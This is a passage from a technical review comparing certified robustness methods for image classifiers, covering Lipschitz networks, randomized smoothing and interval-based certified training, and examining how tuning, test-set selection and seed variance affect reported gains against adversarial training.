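For per-pixel perturbations, the usual design can't represent some very simple scores. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which the absolute weights entering each neuron sum to at most 1 and each activation function acts on one number at a time with a slope of at most 1. These conditions make the whole network 1-Lipschitz.

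The paper studies this design on Boolean data, where every input is a list of d zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart under the per-pixel measure, so a classifier with a robust radius of 1/2 always exists. But for every non-constant function that depends only on the number of ones, including AND, OR and majority, there is a dataset on which no network of this design can certify a radius above 1/(2d).

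For OR, we can compare the all-zero input with the d inputs that contain a single 1. Switching on input i changes a first-layer neuron by the size of its weight wᵢ. These sizes sum to at most 1, so the average change over the d inputs is at most 1/d. Neither the activation functions nor later layers can increase that average, so for at least one input the final score changes by at most 1/d. OR requires the score to change sign between the all-zero input and this one, so one of the two scores is within 1/(2d) of zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this gives a radius of about 0.04 brightness steps.

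The maximum of the inputs avoids the problem. It is also 1-Lipschitz, but it rises by a full 1 whichever input switches on, so the score max − 1/2 certifies the best possible radius. A distance network can compute it with a single neuron of the form

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b, taken over all inputs i.

If every wᵢ and b equal −c and no input is below −c, this is the largest input. Zhang and colleagues proved that two layers of such neurons can represent any Boolean function.

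Networks that sort their values in pairs can also compute a maximum, but only if they are deep. They need more than 12 layers to closely approximate the maximum of 3,072 inputs, and earlier versions had at most four. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, one such network had 97.0 percent clean accuracy and 2.0 percent certified accuracy.

### SortNet against ReLU networks

In Zhang and colleagues' own network, SortNet, each neuron sorts its inputs and adds them up with weights that shrink geometrically from the largest input to the smallest. Sorting is slow, so during training each neuron instead drops inputs at random and takes the largest one left, which gives the same result on average.

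The table compares SortNet with the CTBENCH networks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean, attacked and certified accuracy in percent.

| Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 89.18 / 72.42 / ≈0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
| SortNet | 65.96 / 57.03 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 41.50 / 40.39 |

At 8/255, SortNet certifies five points more than the best CTBENCH network. Its gap to EDAC is only 2.09 points, of which 0.98 come from lower accuracy under attack and 1.11 from undecided inputs. The split is approximate because it relies on a 100-step PGD attack on SortNet.

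This is the closest any certified network in this comparison comes to adversarial training at the larger radius. SortNet's clean accuracy is still 24 points below EDAC's. SortNet is also much larger than CNN7, with about 120 million weights in six layers of up to 5,120 neurons. It is more than 30 points behind the record for adversarial training, which is about 74 percent accuracy under attack, though the record network had far more training data.

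The advantage disappears at 2/255. SortNet trails EDAC by 15.75 points, and all but 0.36 come from its lower accuracy under attack. As with pure IBP, the certificates are nearly exact, and the loss comes from the network itself. Adding a small ordinary network on top, certified with interval bounds, raised SortNet's certified accuracy only to 56.94 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that designing better Lipschitz networks might be more promising than improving relaxations. That still fits the results at 8/255. At smaller radii, mixed losses have since done much better than Lipschitz networks. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP certifies 27.73 percent of images, compared with 18.18 percent for the largest SortNet.

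### Euclidean certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lipschitz certificates do better when the perturbation's size is limited in Euclidean distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network from orthogonal matrices, operations that shift parts of the image sideways, and absolute values, all of which are 1-Lipschitz. The table compares its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy under attack of De Bartolomeis and colleagues' networks at the same radii, in percent.

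| Training | Measure | 36/255 | 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | attacked | 70.2 | 61.4 |
| COAP | attacked | 55.3 | 37.0 |
| LipNeXt | certified | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | certified | 81.7 | 68.6 |

At 36/255, LipNeXt is provably robust on more images than the adversarially trained network classifies correctly under attack. COAP, which relies on a convex relaxation, scores far below both, even when it is evaluated with attacks. Abandoning relaxations therefore seems to help a lot here, but the comparison favors LipNeXt. Its two versions have 256 million and 512 million parameters, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues were studying causes, not trying to set a record. An adversarially trained network of the same size, trained with the same generated images, would probably score higher.

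On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0 percent clean accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A second LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, reaches 41.0 and 22.4 percent. At both radii, the network misclassifies about three quarters of the uncertified images even when they are unaltered.

More capacity helps. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Doubling the width of CNN7 under interval training usually gained less than one point, although those networks were far smaller and were widened less.

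A Lipschitz certificate gives a deterministic guarantee only if the program computes the Lipschitz constant correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes flaws in the reference code of one well-known method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a radius where attacks succeeded on an even larger share. A common way of estimating a layer's constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids that estimate, but Hu and colleagues train it with low-precision numbers, so the reliability of its constant depends on that arithmetic.

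### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing puts no constraint on the network. It starts with any base classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel many times over, and returns the class that wins the most votes. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the base classifier picks the winner and the runner-up. The certified Euclidean radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

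where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.37.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the most fragile one makes all its errors beyond a flat boundary on one side of the image. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ, and p_A can't fall faster for any other classifier. In effect, smoothing is a Lipschitz certificate whose constant, 1/σ, is set by the noise.

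However, smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates it from samples and accepts a small risk α, often 0.001, that the certificate is wrong. Unless the sampling produces a bad estimate, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. Scores from smoothing therefore shouldn't be ranked with scores from Lipschitz bounds or complete verifiers.

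### Where smoothing loses robustness

Noise makes images harder to recognize, so a larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A but lowers p_A and clean accuracy. A better proof can't remove this part of the loss because it comes from the classifier itself, while the rest comes from the certificate.

The confidence interval is one limit on the radius that randomized smoothing can certify. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote shows only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit to only 3.8σ. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the standard Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than necessary and proposes an optimal version that uses extra randomness.

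Many implementations also estimate only p_A and assume that every other vote goes to the runner-up. The radius then shrinks to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is zero or less when p_A is at most one half. If the winner has 45 percent of the votes and no other class has more than 10 percent, the full formula still gives a certified radius of 0.58σ. Using it requires bounds on every class at once, and on ImageNet the usual correction divides α by 1,000. Delattre and colleagues group the unlikely classes together, so only three to five groups need bounds. This tightens the result without extra computation, but they say it doesn't fully explain the gap.

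Vote shares also don't show where the errors are. Suppose the input is a single number, p_A is 0.9, and half of the base classifier's errors are on each side of the input. The nearest boundary is then 1.64σ away, and the smoothed classifier's answer changes at almost exactly that distance. But the certificate must hold even if all the errors are on one side, so the formula gives a radius of only 1.28σ.

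Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, found signs that this is common, using uniform noise from a ball instead of Gaussian noise. If a certificate is as good as possible, slightly enlarging the ball must lower the winner's share of the votes. On CIFAR-10, that share rose for nearly half the correctly classified images. They also proved that probing the classifier with more kinds of noise can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the truth without changing the classifier's accuracy. In general, though, their proof needs a number of noise distributions that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

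Dimension is a further obstacle for per-pixel limits. The corners of a per-pixel ball of radius ε lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre, which is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 8/255. To certify that distance, a classifier with p_A = 0.9 would need σ = 1.36, more than the full range from black to white. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 samples would require σ = 0.54. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't solve this, because for a broad class of distributions the largest per-pixel radius that smoothing can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Ettedgui and colleagues argue that these limits come from certificates that use too little information, not from smoothing itself.

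### How much a tighter analysis recovers

Delattre and colleagues tried to recover some of the loss by using the base classifier's smoothness. If its output can't change abruptly, the worst case assumed in the standard formula can't occur, and the certified radius grows. The gain is largest when the vote is close and shrinks when p_A is near 1 or σ is large.

The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a LiResNet trained on noisy images and smoothed with σ = 0.12. The accuracy computed with the new radius was closer to the accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack than the standard certified accuracy was. This suggests that the standard formula accounts for part of the gap.

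But the new figures are not certificates, because they depend on an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Gradient ascent can miss the steepest direction, which would make the estimate too low and the radius too large. Of the two improvements, only the tighter confidence intervals keep the guarantee. The attacked accuracy is probably too high as well, since Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that they should ideally have attacked the smoothed classifier directly. The experiment therefore can't reliably show how much of the gap better analysis would close.

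### Causes common to all certificates

Convex relaxations can't be the whole explanation, because SortNet doesn't use them and is still almost 16 points behind adversarial training at 2/255. Intervals, Lipschitz constants and vote shares each describe the network with a few numbers that are quick to compute. A certificate based on those numbers has to hold for every network that shares them, and it is usually far too small for a network trained without regard to them. Training can produce networks for which those numbers are nearly sufficient, but so far such networks make many more mistakes on unaltered images. Complete verifiers examine the network in more detail, which may be why the best results at 2/255 depend on them.

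None of this makes the loss inevitable. Accurate networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist in theory, and so do scores with exact Lipschitz certificates. Only smoothing under per-pixel limits has a proven barrier of its own, and Ettedgui and colleagues dispute how fundamental that barrier is.

The comparison is also far from controlled, since the architecture, size and training data change along with the certificate. For example, SortNet has no convolutions, which may be part of the reason it does badly at 2/255. Its result at 8/255 is easier to interpret. ReLU networks have stayed at about 35 percent certified accuracy there, while SortNet reaches 40 percent with a deterministic certificate, so requiring a proof doesn't explain at least five points of the ReLU networks' shortfall.

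## Whether the gap is closing

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has narrowed a little since 2025 among networks of the same architecture. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, the gap between the best certified network and the best empirically robust network has widened since 2020.

### Certified accuracy since 2020

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results for the main interval-based methods. The table below combines these with results for COLT and the two newest methods, CC-Dist (De Palma) and AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues), which both learn from adversarially trained teachers. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

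| Year | Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 |
| 2020 | COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 |
| 2021 | IBP, short warm-up | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 |
| 2022 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, in CTBENCH | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| February 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
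| June 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

At 2/255, the best certified accuracy in the table rose by 4.6 points in six years, while the clean accuracy of the leading methods stayed near 80 percent. The ordinary CNN7 in the 2026 verification benchmark has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent, which is higher than the table's best.

At 8/255, the best result for a ReLU network has risen by only 0.87 points since 2021. SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, is still well ahead at 40.39 percent.

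Not all of the rise at 2/255 comes from better training. COLT's network had only four layers, and verifiers have improved since 2020.

### Accuracy under attack over the same years

The gap between the leading networks has grown by at least six points since 2020. That year, Rice and colleagues reached 59.8 percent accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, using 500,000 extra images, while CROWN-IBP certified 33.38 percent, about 26 points less. The best adversarially trained network now reaches about 74 percent, which is 38 points above AD-CERT and 32 points above the best SortNet trained with generated images. Ten-step PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the 2020 gap was probably smaller than 26 points and the growth larger.

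Most of today's 38-point gap comes from larger networks, better architectures and more training data. A well-trained CNN7 scores about 42.5 percent under attack at 8/255, roughly 31.5 points below the record. The remaining 6.7 points separate it from AD-CERT's network, which has the same architecture.

Better methods have done less for adversarial training on a fixed network. Rice and colleagues traced much of the apparent progress up to 2020 to early stopping. More recently, Melis and colleagues trained a CNN7 to imitate an adversarially trained CNN7, without an interval term. At 2/255, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.62 percent, compared with 72.41 percent for its teacher. At 8/255, the student's accuracy was 41.64 percent and the teacher's was 42.48 percent.

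Certified training for per-pixel limits hasn't benefited from scale in the same way. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods on five architectures, including wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions of CNN7. The wide version did very well, but more than half of the best SABR networks still had the usual width. This was a preliminary test, and its limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured smaller networks.

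De Palma tried a larger teacher on TinyImageNet. The larger teacher, a PreActResNet18, had 39.98 percent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 36.07 percent for a CNN7 teacher. But its student's certified accuracy was only 26.09 percent, compared with 27.40 percent for the smaller teacher's student, and its clean accuracy was about a point lower. The larger teacher had trained for only 30 epochs and the smaller one for 100, so a longer run might give a different result.

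### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

CC-Dist and AD-CERT both use an interval term to keep the student verifiable, but they differ in what the student copies from its teacher.

In CC-Dist, the student imitates the teacher's features, the values that enter the last linear layer. If h(x′) is the student's feature vector on a perturbed image and t(x) is the teacher's on the unaltered one, the ideal loss would be

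max ‖h(x′) − t(x)‖² over all x′ in the ball around x.

Computing this maximum exactly is impractical, so De Palma approximates it by mixing the student's features on an attacked image with their interval bounds, using a weight α. The loss for each feature is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the mixed interval.

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 1, the student's value on the attacked image is 0.8, and the student's interval bounds are 0.2 and 2. With α = 0.01, the setting for 2/255, the mixed interval is [0.794, 0.812] and the loss is about 0.04. With α = 0.5, the setting for 8/255, the interval is [0.5, 1.4] and the loss is 0.25.

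AD-CERT uses the teacher's output probabilities instead:

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α · L_IBP,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Melis and colleagues point out that this gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives the right class a probability of 90 percent and another class 5 percent, the best lead over that class is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger lead. They suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

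The table compares both methods with CC-IBP, which De Palma built CC-Dist on. CC-IBP resembles MTL-IBP but mixes the attacked logits with their bounds before computing the loss. Each cell gives clean, attacked and certified accuracy in percent. The first two columns are averages over six runs, while the AD-CERT figures come from single runs.

| Task | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
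| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 69.03 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 36.06 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 30.00 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 16.75 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 18.35 / 14.12 | – |

At the small radii, CC-Dist improved all three accuracies over CC-IBP. The 95 percent confidence intervals for certified accuracy don't overlap on any of the three datasets. At 2/255, for example, they are 64.43 ± 0.24 for CC-Dist and 63.51 ± 0.25 for CC-IBP.

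The teacher has to be robust. When De Palma replaced it with an ordinary CNN7 at 2/255, the student's certified accuracy fell from 64.60 to 62.52 percent, which is lower than when the student trains without a teacher. The CC-Dist network also takes longer to verify. De Palma estimates about 30 hours at 2/255, compared with 20 for CC-IBP.

At 8/255, CC-Dist raised clean accuracy by about a point but had no significant effect on certified accuracy. De Palma also tried versions that used only the attacked features, only the interval bounds or only unaltered images. Their certified accuracy ranged from 35.06 to 35.55 percent, compared with 35.42 percent for the network without a teacher. He suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

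AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on all three tasks for which the table gives its results, but lower clean accuracy than CC-Dist. On MNIST, it certifies only one more test image than the best ReLU network in CTBENCH at a radius of 0.1, and only three more at 0.3.

Some of the other gains may be equally fragile. Melis and colleagues report a second set of results for AD-CERT, from a comparison of distillation methods under identical settings. In these results, certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.60 percent, which reduces the lead over CTBENCH's MTL-IBP from 0.43 to 0.19 points. At 2/255 it is 65.20 percent, slightly higher than in the first set.

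### Older methods with better tuning

A new method usually looks better than an old one partly because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Kaulen and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same tuning budget.

Kaulen and colleagues also objected to comparing methods at a single setting, because researchers choose different points along the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the networks for which they found no other that was at least as good on both measures and better on one.

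For each method and task, an automated search trained 300 networks in three runs of 100. It varied the learning rate, training radius, attack and loss weights, among other settings. Because complete verification was too slow for so many networks, the search scored them with fast incomplete verifiers. α,β-CROWN then checked some of the best networks.

The table compares CTBENCH's networks with the ones that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their own fronts. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy in percent.

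| Task | Method | CTBENCH | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
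| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Tuning explains a large part of the apparent progress at 2/255. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 9.27 points higher than CROWN-IBP's in the original papers, 7.30 points higher in CTBENCH, and only 3.60 points higher after retuning. CROWN-IBP, which dates from around the same time as COLT, turns out to match COLT's certified accuracy. It did poorly earlier partly because later researchers had dropped a gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which Kaulen and colleagues found to be crucial.

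Certified training has still made progress at small radii. Retuned MTL-IBP certifies 8.55 points more than retuned IBP at 2/255 and 9.07 points more on TinyImageNet.

At 8/255, plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the four retuned networks. Newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy at this radius, and tuning accounts for much of that too. IBP's published result from 2021 was 48.94 percent clean and 34.97 percent certified accuracy, and a retuned IBP network reaches 52.59 and 35.09 percent. CC-Dist has almost the same certified accuracy, 35.05 percent, with 55.18 percent clean accuracy. Clean accuracy has risen 6.24 points since 2021, and better tuning of IBP could have produced 3.65 of them.

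The retuned networks also raise doubts about the gains from distillation. One SABR network at 2/255 has 81.96 percent clean and 64.11 percent certified accuracy, very close to CC-Dist's average. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has 2.48 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and nearly the same clean accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, a retuned IBP network certifies 94.00 percent of test images, two images more than AD-CERT. A teacher may still help a well-tuned method, but neither CC-Dist nor AD-CERT has been tuned with the same search.

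The search may have missed better MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, because the incomplete verifiers ranked the ten finalists there differently from α,β-CROWN (rank correlation 0.33). At 8/255 the two rankings almost agreed (0.98).

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in certified training commonly choose their settings based on accuracy on the test images. De Palma acknowledges doing so, in line with earlier work, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. This inflates the scores, because some settings do well on those images by luck.

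If ten settings were equally good and each network's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, the figure Mao and colleagues found for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the best of the ten would score on average about 0.57 points above its true level. This is more than some published improvements.

Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating their CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The networks tuned on the test set were better for all four methods at 2/255, and almost always better at 8/255. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated performance on new images. If the final networks tuned on held-out images were trained only on the remaining 40,000, part of the difference would come from having less data.

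Inflation doesn't necessarily change the gap, since researchers often choose adversarially trained networks in the same way, but it can distort the trend. CTBENCH tried up to 250 settings per benchmark and Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 per method, while earlier researchers mostly tuned by hand. A larger search is more likely to find a network that scores well by chance, so some of the recent rise in certified accuracy may come from larger searches.

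### Variation between random seeds

Two training runs with identical settings give different networks because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Le and Cao (2026) argue in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that the resulting variation in certified robustness is larger than most claimed improvements.

Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each one once it reached 99.4 percent test accuracy. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove robustness on the same 100 test images for every network. At a radius of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3 percent with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, although the standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057. When the task was detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of certified accuracy reached 11.8 points.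 The 11 papers on certified robustness that they surveyed claimed maximum gains of between 2.04 and 9.85 points, without confidence intervals.

These standard deviations don't apply to certified training. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and the certified accuracy of their MNIST networks falls steeply with the radius, from 81.6 percent at 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008. At about 30 points per thousandth, networks that differ only slightly in the radius they can withstand will differ widely in certified accuracy at 0.007.

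Networks from certified training vary much less. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points over three seeds, and the CTBENCH figures for CIFAR-10 range from 0.18 to 0.68. Kaulen's group treats any difference above 0.5 points as significant, which is too lenient for comparing single runs because both runs vary. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.37 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.52, so a gain of less than about one point could easily be chance.

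By this standard, most of the individual improvements at 2/255 are too small to trust. De Palma calculates that SABR improved certified accuracy by 0.87 points over the best earlier method, STAPS by 0.14 and CC-IBP by 0.50. AD-CERT leads the best CC-Dist network by 0.48 points. All of these gains come from single runs. CC-Dist's gain of 0.92 points is about the same size as SABR's but much more reliable, because it is the difference between averages over six runs.

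Together, however, the steps add up to more than chance variation. SABR's published figure from 2022 is 2.24 points below AD-CERT's. On TinyImageNet, SABR's gain of 2.59 points and STAPS's gain of 1.70 points would also exceed chance variation, provided the random seed affects results about as much there as on CIFAR-10.

### The answer by radius, norm and scale

CNN7 allows the fairest comparison over time, because researchers have used it for both kinds of training. The table gives CNN7's best accuracy under attack and best certified accuracy, first in CTBENCH and then with the 2026 results included.

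| Task | CTBENCH: attacked / certified | Gap | 2026: attacked / certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.42 / 64.41 | 8.01 | 73.62 / 66.04 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.48 / 35.41 | 7.07 | 42.55 / 35.84 | 6.71 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 / 27.73 | 5.43 | 34.17 / 30.67 | 3.50 |

The gap shrank on all three tasks, but the changes on CIFAR-10 were less than half a point and could be chance. At 2/255 both kinds of training improved by one or two points, so most of the certified gain only offset the empirical one. At 8/255 neither improved noticeably. The gap narrowed more on TinyImageNet through tuning an existing method, but the winning network was found by a search on the test images.

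The norm matters as much as the radius. With a Euclidean limit of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of networks trained without generated images rose from 65.21 percent in Altstidl and colleagues' experiments to 73.2 percent with LipNeXt. Those studies include no adversarially trained network of comparable size and training data, so they can't show whether the Euclidean gap is closing.

Some results give reason for optimism. At small radii and under Euclidean limits, certified accuracy has risen by more than seed variation can explain. The search by Kaulen and colleagues also found large gains in methods that others had already tuned, so the newest methods may have room to improve too. LipNeXt shows that certified networks can benefit from more parameters and generated images, at least under a Euclidean limit.

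The evidence that the gap is not closing is strongest for per-pixel limits of 8/255. Five years of new loss functions have added less than a percentage point to the certified accuracy of ReLU networks at that limit, and a well-tuned version of the oldest method does about as well as the newest ones. Kaulen and colleagues see a similar barrier on MNIST at 0.3, where every method they tuned gave nearly the same results.

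Adversarial training also scales more easily. Its best networks are far larger than CNN7, and testing them requires only running attacks. A ReLU network trained for certification has to stay small enough to verify, and verification times out more often on wider versions of CNN7. De Palma estimates that verifying even a CC-Dist network of the usual width on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet64 would take two weeks on one graphics card.
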